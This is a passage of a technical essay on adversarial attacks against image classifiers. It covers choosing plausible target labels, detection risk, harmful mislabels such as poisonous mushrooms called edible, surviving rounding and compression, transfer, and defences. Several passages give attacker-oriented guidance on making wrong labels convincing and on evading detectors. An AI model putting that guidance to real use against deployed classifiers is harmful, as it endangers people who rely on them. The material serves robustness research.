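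ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. A model given only the name produces the same embedding for both, so their similarity is 1, the maximum. Choosing the target by name similarity would therefore make the machine the best target for a photograph of the bird. A person who saw only the label "crane" would not notice the error, but anyone who saw a description or an example picture of the new class would notice it immediately. WordNet avoids this problem because it has separate entries for the two meanings.

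Attackers could avoid some of these mismatches by keeping only the classes with a Wu–Palmer similarity above 0.7, then choosing the one with the highest logit for the picture. For the mixing bowl, this would probably favour "soup bowl" over "eggnog", since WordNet treats eggnog as a drink. That choice would be safer for a visibly empty bowl than for one full of something pale and creamy, where "eggnog" might be the more convincing label.

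Even the best combination of scores does not measure what the observer knows. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021), people without special training accepted or rejected a classifier's labels for pictures of dogs. One picture showed an Eskimo dog that the classifier had mistaken for a malamute, and the researchers noted that these users had trouble telling such similar breeds apart. No attack caused these errors, but an attacker who chose "malamute" as a target would benefit from the same difficulty.

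The information shown with a label also seemed to affect whether people accepted it. Some participants saw heatmaps that often highlighted the dog's face, and others saw three photographs of the predicted breed. The researchers thought both made wrong labels more convincing, because a face looks like relevant evidence and the photographs showed almost identical dogs. A third group saw maps that highlighted the dog's whole body or irrelevant parts of the picture, and rejected more of the wrong labels. These explanations are less certain than the differences between the groups, because the researchers inferred them afterwards from individual pictures.

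## The trade-off between a small pixel change and a plausible label

Let $D_t(x)$ be the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network label image $x$ as class $t$. The shortest perturbation that produces any wrong label has length

$$D_{\min}(x) = \min_{k \neq c} D_k(x) \;\le\; D_t(x) .$$

As the first section noted, the smallest untargeted perturbation is never larger than the smallest targeted one, whatever the image, network or norm.

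An attacker who wants a plausible label can usually choose among several. If $A$ is the set of labels that a person would accept, the smallest pixel change that reaches one of them is $D_A(x) = \min_{t \in A} D_t(x)$, which lies between $D_{\min}$ and the distance to any single label in $A$. In the two-pixel example, the distances to $n$, $s$ and $t$ are 0.24, 0.35 and 0.41, so an attacker who would accept either $s$ or $t$ needs a change of 0.35. If $n$ were plausible too, the attacker would need only 0.24, the same as with no restriction on the label.

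### Results that seem to break the inequality

The inequality applies to exact distances, but attacks find only upper bounds on them, which may be loose. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.85 when any wrong label would do, while Carlini and Wagner's averaged 0.51 even when aimed at the hardest of the nine wrong classes. These averages appear to contradict the inequality because DeepFool missed much shorter perturbations, in part by choosing the nearest class from linear estimates.

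Averages can also mislead when an attack sometimes fails. One of the loss functions that Carlini and Wagner tried on handwritten digits gave these results:

| Target class | Average L2 length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 4.55 | 80% |
| Random | 3.22 | 44% |
| Hardest | 2.93 | 18% |

The averages include only successful attacks, and with the hardest target the attack probably succeeded only on digits that were easy to move. This may be why the average perturbation gets shorter as the target gets harder. A fair comparison would use the same images for every target.

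### What a particular label costs

Carlini and Wagner published the best-known figures by target class in 2016. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbations from their main attack, which succeeded every time. For ImageNet, the first column is for an untargeted attack and the third is for an attack aimed at the least likely class.

| Images | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class | Hardest ÷ easiest |
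|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |

The average distance of 0.17 for CIFAR-10 is probably too low. The network misclassified about 20% of the test images before any perturbation, so those images didn't need one. Carlini and Wagner excluded such images on ImageNet for this reason, but apparently not on CIFAR-10. If a fifth of the distances were zero, the average for the other images would be about 0.21.

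ImageNet's range is wide partly because each image has 999 wrong classes. With more classes, the nearest one tends to be closer and the furthest one farther away.

The extra pixel change is large as a ratio but hard to see. An L2 length of 2.22 corresponds to a typical change of about one 8-bit step across an ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels. This length is below the smallest L2 limit in Laidlaw and colleagues' test, where people rarely noticed the noise, so an attacker with full access to an undefended network can choose almost any label and still keep the change hard to notice.

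Carlini and Wagner write that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of 1 step, is enough to produce any desired label. Their average L-infinity changes are slightly larger for targeted attacks, at about 1.5 steps for a random target and 2.5 for the least likely class, compared with about 1 for an untargeted attack.

More recent work mostly reports success rates, as Filus and Cruz-Duarte did for similar and dissimilar targets. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), which uses CLIP to attack other networks, gives rates for individual targets on CIFAR-100. Against a ResNet, the attack produced "bicycle" 95.3% of the time and "road" only 14.6%. "Road" also had the lowest success rate of the five listed targets on the other four networks. The paper attributes this to some classes depending on features, such as colours, that adversarial perturbations can't easily imitate. But a low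 success rate doesn't show how much larger a perturbation would need to be to produce "road".

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, did measure distances. They used three sets of images: photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 dishes, and pictures made by 10 image generators, labelled by generator. They resized each set to four resolutions and trained 16 networks at each resolution, some with defences. They then ran PGD in small steps, with practically no limit on the total perturbation, and stopped when the label changed.

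The table shows the change that was enough for 90% of images, using the most robust network in each case. The paper reports mean squared errors, which are converted here to typical changes in 8-bit steps.

| Pictures | Width in pixels | Any wrong label | Average target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 64 | 6.6 | 12.9 | 16.5 |
| Seeds | 400 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Dishes | 64 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
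| Dishes | 400 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Generated pictures | 64 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Generated pictures | 400 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Across the four resolutions, targeted perturbations were on average 1.5 to 2.0 times as long as untargeted ones, and 1.7 to 2.5 times as long for the hardest target. Some of this extra length may come from the search, because the researchers tuned the step size for the untargeted attacks but fixed it for the targeted ones. Their "hardest target" is a single class for the whole dataset, whereas Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 figure uses the hardest class for each image.

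These numbers don't show whether moving an image toward a similar class takes a smaller pixel change. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared every pair of original and target classes, which could answer the question, but they left the results out of the paper to save space.

They also prove a theorem which suggests that the relative cost of choosing a target should vanish as images gain pixels. Let $V_0$ be the smallest share of the pixel box $[0,1]^n$ that the network assigns to any class. The theorem guarantees untargeted perturbations within some L2 radius, and to guarantee a chosen target it needs to extend that radius by only a little more than

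$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}} ,$$

however many pixels there are. If every class had at least a thousandth of the box, this would be about 1.5.

The theorem doesn't explain the measured increases in perturbation length. An extra 1.5 is negligible only when the perturbation is already much longer than that, but Carlini and Wagner's untargeted ImageNet perturbations averaged 0.32. The proof also assumes that each class's pictures are spread widely through the pixel box. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found instead that the share of the box a class occupies shrinks at least exponentially as pixels are added, which makes the guarantee empty. In their experiments, the relative increase in length fell between the lowest and highest resolutions for seeds and dishes, but rose slightly for generated pictures.

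### Why a plausible class is often close

It may seem obvious that similar classes have nearby boundaries, but the geometry of the last layer gives only a small discount for similarity. For the previous section's idealised picture, whose features point exactly along its own class's template, the distance to the boundary with $t$ in feature space is

$$\frac{m_t}{\|w_t - w_c\|_2} = \|\phi\|_2 \sqrt{\frac{1 - \operatorname{Vis}(c, t)}{2}} .$$

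The distance is 0.61 times the length of the feature vector for "eggnog", which has a visual similarity of 0.25 to "mixing bowl", and 0.69 times for a class with a similarity of 0.05. "Eggnog" is only 11% closer because similarity reduces the margin but also makes it fall more slowly as the features move.

The particular photograph probably matters more. If the bowl contains something pale and creamy, the photograph's features may lie partly along the template for "eggnog". This reduces the margin without changing $w_t - w_c$, so the boundary is closer.

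The mistakes networks make on unaltered pictures suggest that pictures often lie close to boundaries with related classes. In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022), an 18-layer ResNet sorted photographs into ten broad groups with 96.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 71.2% when the task was to choose among the 253 classes within those groups. The ten-group network labelled only 0.08% of bird pictures as cars.

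Attacks that stop at the nearest boundary also often give the image a related label. In *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro used WordNet to divide ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups, such as dogs (130 labels), birds (59) and devices (172). They ran DeepFool against a 50-layer ResNet on 3,000 photographs. It changed the label of 98.3% of the photographs but moved only 35.8% of them into another group. About 64% of the successful attacks stayed in the original group, compared with about 10% for wrong labels picked at random. Ozbulak and colleagues found that 84% of their altered mammal images received the label of another mammal.

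In nearly two thirds of its successes, DeepFool produced a label from the original group without needing a larger pixel change. Those labels aren't necessarily all plausible, because the groups are broad, and one of them is "implements, containers, misc. objects". The groups can also be too narrow to include every plausible label, since they presumably separate "mixing bowl" from "eggnog".

When the nearest class isn't plausible, the attacker has to search for the plausible class that needs the smallest pixel change. *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2022) describes a search with the opposite purpose, which forces a label outside the original group by trying the outside classes in order of their logits, highest first, until one works. An attacker who wants a plausible label could try the classes in $A$ in the same order. It would be better to continue after the first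 success, because the class with the highest logit may not be the nearest.

### Who could notice

Whether the extra pixels are worth it depends on what people see.

| Pixel change | Wrong label | Someone who sees only the image | Someone who sees the image and the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Plausible | Notices nothing | Notices nothing, unless they know the subject well |
| Small | Implausible | Notices nothing | Notices the label |
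| Large | Plausible | Notices the image | Notices the image but may accept the label |
| Large | Implausible | Notices the image | Notices both |

When software acts on the label without a person checking it, nobody notices any of the four. The software might reject some labels, though. For example, a car's software could ignore a road sign labelled "turnip" but accept any speed limit.

No published study appears to have measured the trade-off between pixel change and people's acceptance of wrong labels on the same images. LabelFool's human test compared whole attacks. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, came close. They attacked a 101-layer ResNet with untargeted iterated FGSM, using validation photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. The attack took at most ten steps of 0.001, which total about 2.5 levels on the 0–255 scale if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Five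 people then saw each altered picture with its new label and said whether the label was relevant.

At least four of the five people accepted the network's new label for 22% of the pictures on which the attack succeeded. One of these pictures showed a jeep with a red cross on it, which the network now called an ambulance. By the same test, people accepted about 58% of the network's ordinary mistakes on unaltered pictures. Many of those pictures contained more than one object, so the "wrong" label was often true, as "wing" is for a picture of an airliner. The attack started from pictures that the network had classified correctly, which may have been less likely to have a second reasonable label.

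Stock and Cisse used a single small perturbation limit and no chosen target classes, so their study can't show how acceptance changes with perturbation size. They also didn't ask whether the pictures looked altered. In a survey reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants judged whether bird photographs with changes of up to 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps had been altered, but they did not judge any labels.

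Without a joint study, a rough calculation can combine the two risks. If a person notices the image with probability $p$ and the label with probability $q$, and the two are independent, they notice something with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)(1 - q) .$$

On a strongly defended network, a plausible label might need an L2 perturbation of 9.4, while the nearest label needs only 4.7. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants noticed changes at these limits 51% and 12% of the time, respectively. If 10% of people would notice that the plausible label is wrong (an invented figure), the total risk that someone notices either the change or the label is 56%. The nearest label is safer only if fewer than half of people would notice that it is wrong.

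The threshold is much lower on an undefended network. If people judge the image to be altered 8% of the time when the attacker targets the plausible label and 4% when the attacker targets the nearest one, the nearest label is safer only if fewer than about 14% of people would notice that the label is wrong. The attacker should therefore usually accept the larger pixel change to get the plausible label.

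The risk that someone notices the pixel change and the risk that they doubt the label may not be independent. An odd label could make someone look more closely at the picture, and a visible change could make a wrong label easier to believe. In one experiment in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), people saw altered handwritten digits and tried to identify the machine's wrong answers, and 89% of them did better than chance even though the original digits were still recognisable.

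### How much harm the label does

A wrong label can be easy to produce and hard to notice, yet harmless. Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022), in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, argue that an image should count as adversarial only if its new label is unrelated in meaning to the true one. Under this definition, an attack succeeds if the classifier labels a mug a "turnip", but not if it labels the mug a "cup". Kumano and colleagues likewise consider the error trivial when a Persian cat is labelled "Siamese cat", but dangerous when a cat is labelled as a sign for a minimum speed of 120 km/h.

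This is almost the reverse of LabelFool's aim, which is to choose the label that best hides an attack from a person. Zhao and colleagues would count that kind of label as a failure.

They tested their definition on Google Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service whose full list of labels they did not have. They used four other networks to alter 400 photographs, changing each pixel value by up to 16 steps. One person then spent about 27 hours checking whether any of the service's top ten labels was related to the true one. With the best attack, label detection gave no related label for 35% of the altered pictures, compared with 9.75% of the originals, so the attack accounts for about 25 percentage points. Object detection failed on 62.5% of the altered pictures and 31.5% of the originals.

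Shamsabadi and colleagues build a similar rule into the attack itself. If $G$ is the group that contains the original label, their attack, FilterFool, minimises

$$\sum_{k \in G} \max(z_k, 0) \;-\; \max_{k \notin G} z_k$$

along with a term that keeps the altered picture close to the output of an ordinary image filter. The first part lowers every positive logit in the group, and the second raises the best logit outside it. Against the network it was designed to fool, FilterFool moved at least 99.9% of pictures into another group, compared with DeepFool's 35.8%. It doesn't minimise the pixel change, so these results don't show what leaving the group costs.

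Kumano and colleagues' results suggest that the trade-off can be small. On an ordinary ImageNet network, a standard attack left 12.2% of pictures with a label in the correct group, and attacks designed to move the label out of that group reduced this to zero. On a network trained to resist attacks, the share fell only from 26.1% to 21.5%.

Zhao and colleagues are right that counting every changed label exaggerates the success of some attacks. Some of their examples are hardly errors. A basenji is a dog, so "dog" is a correct but less specific label. Even a wrong breed may not matter to someone searching holiday photographs.

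But their rule also treats two sibling classes as related, and a classifier may be used mainly to tell siblings apart. *FungiTastic* (2025), a benchmark of mushroom photographs, includes a penalty of 100 for labelling a poisonous species as edible, 1 for the reverse, and 0 for confusing two poisonous species. WordNet similarity can't reproduce these penalties, because it gives a pair of classes the same score in both directions.

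The class groups used by Shamsabadi and colleagues have the same weakness. One group combines food, plants and fungi, so it contains both ImageNet's class for gyromitra, a genus that includes poisonous false morels, and its class for hen-of-the-woods, which people eat. Because the two classes share a group, FilterFool would avoid changing one label to the other, although that could be the most harmful label available.

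Zhao and colleagues accept that the definition should depend on the use. If someone alters a bedroom photograph so that a classifier can't tell it was taken inside their home, the label "living room" is no help. Shamsabadi and colleagues' method can also use other groups, such as private and non-private scenes. A more general measure would give each kind of error its own cost, $W(y, t)$, and average it over the attacked images:

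$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} W\bigl(y_i,\, f(x_i + r_i)\bigr) .$$

If $W$ is 1 for every wrong label, this is the error rate. If $W$ is 1 only for labels in another group, it measures how often the attack produces such a label. For mushrooms, $W$ could be the 100-to-1 penalties.

An attacker who wants a label that is both plausible and harmful has to satisfy two conditions. If $B$ is the set of labels that do enough harm, the shortest perturbation satisfies

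$$D_{A \cap B}(x) \;\ge\; \max\bigl(D_A(x),\, D_B(x)\bigr) \;\ge\; D_{\min}(x) .$$

An image of a Persian cat may have no wrong label that is both plausible and harmful, since the plausible ones are other cats and do no harm. But labeling a poisonous mushroom as an edible lookalike is both. People who can't tell the two mushrooms apart are most at risk, and they are also the most likely to rely on a classifier.

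The speed limits "30" and "80" are close in meaning, and confusing them could cause a crash, but anyone who saw the label "80" beside a picture of a 30 sign would notice the error. The attack is dangerous in a car that acts on the label without showing it to anyone, because the label doesn't need to look plausible to a person.

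## What happens to examples that stop just past the boundary

An attack that makes the smallest change needed leaves the target class barely ahead. If the logit for "mixing bowl" starts 3 above the logit for "eggnog", a boundary step with DeepFool's 2% overshoot puts "eggnog" ahead by 0.06 in a linear model. With no other classes, the softmax would give "eggnog" a probability of 51.5% and "mixing bowl" 48.5%. Later changes to the picture, even from saving it to a file, can bring back the original label.

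### Rounding to whole pixel values

In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' comparison with FGSM, DeepFool's perturbations on GoogLeNet had an average L2 length 0.0019 times that of the image. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, the typical change is 0.0019 × 0.5 = 0.00095, or about a quarter of one 8-bit step (0.0039). Saving the image in 8-bit format rounds each value to the nearest step, which erases every change smaller than half a step.

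If the changes to the pixel values follow a bell curve, about 4% of them are larger than half a step, and rounding turns nearly all of these into one full step. In a linear model, the rounded perturbation would lower the margin by only 39% of the amount needed, so the picture would get its old label back. Uneven perturbations survive rounding better. If the whole perturbation were spread equally over 1% of the values, each would change by 2.4 steps, which rounds to 2. That keeps 83% of the effect, which is still not enough to reach the boundary.

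These figures are approximate because networks preprocess images differently. Some tools only rescale the pixel values, while others subtract the average colour of the training set. If Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the image's length after such a subtraction, both the length and the typical change would be smaller.

In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran published attacks with default settings on 100 ImageNet photographs. They then converted the altered images to whole pixel values and checked the labels again to measure how much damage the conversion did.

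| Attack | Network | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 34-layer ResNet | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | Inception v3 | 100% | 10% |
| Szegedy and colleagues' method | Inception v3 | 100% | 77% |
| Iterated FGSM | Inception v3 | 100% | 100% |

Rounding undid none of iterated FGSM's successes because the attack moves pixel values by whole steps. Bu and colleagues also tried Foolbox, a library of attacks, whose version of the attack can search back towards the original image for the exact boundary. With that search switched on, rounding undid 90% of the successes. The search makes the attack vulnerable to rounding both by leaving the image at the boundary and by producing fractional pixel values.

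Carlini and Wagner expected rounding to "slightly degrade" an adversarial example. They correct for this with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, and they report that it never failed. Their published success rates include rounding, so the 10% in the table is for their attack without the search. On handwritten digits, Bu and colleagues found that the search raised success after rounding from 23% to almost 100%, with practically no extra distortion.

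An attacker can also plan for rounding from the start. In the bell-curve example, the attacker could change only the 12% of pixel values with the largest planned changes, moving each by one full step. In a linear model, this reaches the boundary with a perturbation about 1.45 times as long as the original. *DMS* (2024) uses a related idea, rounding each value in the direction the gradient indicates instead of to the nearest whole number.

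Boundary projection, the attack in *Walking on the Edge* (2019), rounds pixel values after every iteration so that later iterations can correct the rounding errors. It also lengthens very short moves, because rounding erases almost all of a move shorter than about 0.1 on a 299-by-299-pixel image. On ImageNet, its perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.28 with whole pixel values, compared with 0.16 when fractions were allowed. Rounding only at the end gave 1.43. On handwritten digits, requiring whole values made little difference (1.37 against 1.35), because those perturbations are much larger than a single rounding step.

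### Compression, noise and longer steps

JPEG compression also rounds, but it works on the strengths of frequencies instead of pixel values. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block by the strengths of its coarse and fine patterns, and rounds each strength to a multiple of some fixed number. Suppose that number is 10 and one of the strengths in the original JPEG is 30. If a perturbation raises the strength to 33, saving the picture again restores it to 30. If the perturbation raises it to 36, saving makes it 40, which is a larger change than the attacker made. *Feature Distillation* (2018) uses this rounding as a defence by adding another rounding step before the picture reaches the network.

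In a linear model, random noise is less effective than rounding at moving the image back across the boundary, because it doesn't cancel the perturbation. Suppose the original 224-by-224 image was 0.37 from the boundary, equivalent to changing each pixel value by a quarter of an 8-bit step. The 2% overshoot leaves the altered image about 0.007 past the boundary. Noise with a standard deviation of one step would push it back across only about 3% of the time, since almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. Even very strong noise would push it back at most half the time.

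The obvious remedy is a larger overshoot. An overshoot of 50% would put "eggnog" ahead by 1.5 instead of 0.06 and raise its probability to 82%, but it would also make the perturbation half again as long. In a linear model where the changes follow a bell curve, doubling the boundary step would more than make up for rounding.

Bu and colleagues doubled DeepFool's step, but this raised success after rounding only from 23% to 24%, while the mean squared error grew 2.7 times. They don't explain why the gain was so small. The boundary may curve, so that a direction that is good for reaching it is poor for going deeper into the new class.

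Raising the confidence parameter in Carlini and Wagner's attack worked much better than overshooting. Success after rounding rose from 10% to 99%, while the typical pixel change about doubled. Their attack recomputes its direction as it runs, whereas overshooting only moves the image further in the existing direction. The two tests used different networks, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that continuing to optimise after the label changes makes the new label more durable than overshooting does.

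### Why the smallest perturbations rarely fool another network

An attacker who can't read a network's weights may attack a substitute and hope that the result also fools the target network. A minimal perturbation follows the shortest path to the substitute's boundary, which may not be the shortest path to the target's. If both boundaries are equally far away and the two paths are 70 degrees apart, then in a linear model the perturbation has to be 2.9 times as long to fool the target as to fool the substitute. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, also find that transfer depends on how well the two models' gradients align, how steep the target's gradients are, and how stable the substitute's loss is. They therefore use attacks that seek the most confident error within a limit on perturbation size, rather than the shortest perturbation.

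Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, measured transfer between 18-layer ResNets that differed only in their random training seed, using CIFAR-10 images that both networks classified correctly.

| Attack | Average L2 length | Also fooled the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 0 | 0.18 | 3.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.41 | 5.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 30 | 0.99 | 82.9% |
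| PGD, budget of 8 steps | 1.41 | 89.9% |

DeepFool's images almost always failed to transfer between the two networks, even though the networks were as similar as separately trained networks can be. Ravikumar and colleagues attribute this to low-confidence errors specific to one network. They advise against raising DeepFool's confidence, because that defeats the purpose of a minimal attack.

The lead in logits doesn't reliably predict transfer. On ResNets trained with a different optimiser, reaching the same confidence of 30 took a perturbation with an L2 length of only 0.27, and just 25% of the images transferred. The length of the perturbation doesn't reliably predict transfer either. On VGG11, an 11-layer network, the high-confidence attack transferred 95% of the time with a length of 1.19, while PGD transferred 59% of the time with a length of 1.57.

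*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred much worse than iterated FGSM. Targeted attacks, which aim for a specific label, transferred much less often than untargeted ones. Feature matching made targeted attacks transfer well on CIFAR-10 but barely helped on ImageNet.

### Traces in feature space

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) tested on CIFAR-10 whether adversarial images lie unusually close to a boundary, which could help a defender detect them. They measured the distance using DeepFool with a search for the exact boundary. Natural images were slightly closer on average, with a mean L2 distance to the nearest boundary of 0.27, compared with 0.37 for adversarial images.

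These adversarial images came from PGD with a fixed budget. On the straight line from the original to the altered image, the label changed 43% of the way along on average, so the attack went well past the boundary. DeepFool would move an image that started 0.27 from a boundary only about 0.005 beyond it, and a defender could notice that the top two scores were almost tied. This check would raise false alarms because some natural images are nearly tied as well, and an attacker could evade it by moving the image further past the boundary.

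Roth and colleagues found that PGD moved the features much further than random noise of about the same size did, and that much more of the movement lay along $w_t - w_c$, the difference between the weights of the new and the original class. Adding noise to an altered image partly reversed this movement. The original class gained probability faster than any other class, but it usually did not become the most probable, so noise alone usually didn't restore the original label.

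Their test looks for the reversal instead. For an image with label $y$, it adds noise $\eta$ many times and measures how much the margin against each other class $k$ falls:

$$T_k(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\eta\bigl[m_k(x) - m_k(x+\eta)\bigr] - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} .$$

Here $m_k$ is the logit of $y$ minus the logit of $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the fall for ordinary images of class $y$. The test flags the image if any $T_k$ exceeds its threshold. The class with the largest excess is the predicted true label.

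On a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of PGD's images and wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary ones. On five ImageNet networks, it caught at least 99.6% and wrongly flagged at most 1.9%. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, it caught 91.6% and wrongly flagged 4.8%. Roth and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew about the test and averaged the gradient over 100 noisy copies of the image. This lowered the detection rate on the wide ResNet to 71.4%.

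Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues soon defeated the test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), they circumvented thirteen recently published defences by adapting an attack to each one. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes the attack on Roth and colleagues' test as making the altered image's logits match those of another image. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) repeats the general objection that a test built around certain adversarial examples may not catch others. The features that Roth and colleagues found are therefore typical of standard attacks, but an attacker can avoid them.

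### Training on images near the boundary

A defender can also try to move the boundary away from images by training the network on altered images with their correct labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this with DeepFool's images for five passes through the training data. The average distance to the boundary grew by 50% on handwritten digits and, as mentioned earlier, by 40% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images also improved slightly. For example, one CIFAR-10 network's error rate fell from 22.6% to 20.0%.

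These gains were measured with DeepFool, which can greatly overestimate the robustness of a defended network. All five training passes also used the same images, so the images were not updated as the boundary moved.

*Walking on the Edge* describes a training method that makes new adversarial images after every pass. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbations that the strongest reliable attack needed against each network, with 100 iterations per image.

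| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 1.37 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.24 | 1.58 |
| DDN | 0.68 | 2.27 |
| Boundary projection | 0.69 | 2.73 |
| PGD | 0.87 | 2.00 |

DDN and boundary projection both stop close to the boundary, and training on their images tripled the distance from an image to the boundary on CIFAR-10, so images just past the boundary are useful for training if the defender keeps replacing them. PGD's images worked better than these on CIFAR-10 but worse on digits.

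In *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation*, Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2019) fitted a flat boundary between two classes in feature space, moved an image's features at right angles to it, and used a decoder to turn the result into a new image. They then trained the network on these new images with the original labels.

| Pictures | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
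| Handwritten digits | FGSM | 1.8% | 21.7% |
| Handwritten digits | PGD | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| House numbers | FGSM | 17.2% | 21.6% |
| House numbers | PGD | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Faces, smiling or not | FGSM | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| Faces, smiling or not | PGD | 12.3% | 11.8% |

The gains from retraining were modest on digits, small on house numbers and absent on faces. Zhou and colleagues tested the retrained networks on images made against the original ones, but a determined attacker would make new images against the retrained network, so the results are little evidence of protection from such an attacker. Accuracy on ordinary digits rose from 99.1% to 99.3% in the best case, but the researchers had made the extra training pictures from 500 of the test digits, which may account for some of the increase.

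Training with a fixed budget is now the standard approach, and RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, tests the resulting networks with AutoAttack. Its main CIFAR-10 test allows changes of up to 8 steps. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses 98 of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 networks, published between 2018 and 2024, to study how much accuracy on unaltered pictures networks lose when they are made robust. For example, Roth and colleagues report that an ordinary wide ResNet classified 96.2% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 2.6% of those altered by PGD, while one trained by Mądry and colleagues' method got 87.3% and 55.2%.

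Progress on networks of a fixed size has been slow. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists a 2020 method that reached 81.1% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 50.1% under AutoAttack with an 18-layer network, and a 2023 method that reached 81.9% and 49.4%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that another 2026 method, using a larger network, got 86.4% of ordinary pictures right and 48.1% under the hardest test. The same paper describes some loss of ordinary accuracy as a common trade-off. Very large networks and extra training data give better results, but even a defended 18-layer network is far harder to fool than an undefended one, which a change of a step or two will usually fool.

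### When the target class starts to show

Adversarial training also changes what a successful perturbation looks like. Suppose the margin is 2 and depends on two patterns in the image, one visible to people and one invisible. In an ordinary network, each unit of the visible pattern raises the target's score by 1 point relative to the current class, and each unit of the invisible pattern raises it by 5. Adversarial training penalizes errors caused by small changes, which reduces the 5 to, say, 0.2.

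| Network | Change in visible pattern | Change in invisible pattern | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Adversarially trained | 1.92 | 0.38 | 1.96 |

The boundary is now five times as far away, and nearly all of the extra change is visible. The attacker no longer has a direction in which a small change is enough to cross it, and has to add things that people also associate with the target class. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* supports this account. It reports that, in adversarially trained networks, images with similar features also tend to look alike to people.

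On a robust network, the choice of target label affects how the picture looks. To get the label "eggnog", the attacker might have to make the inside of the mixing bowl paler and creamier, which looks natural. To get "viaduct", the attacker might have to add faint arches, which don't belong in a bowl and can make the picture look wrong. On an ordinary network, both changes could be invisible.

If an image changes enough, its new label becomes correct, as with the altered digits described earlier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show a handwritten 1 turning into a 7 as they enlarge DeepFool's perturbation, and they suggest that such images explain why training on oversized perturbations can do harm. Zhou and colleagues moved a 0 towards the class 5 and produced images near the boundary that people would struggle to read as either digit. Training a network to label such an image "0" may teach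 it a mistake.
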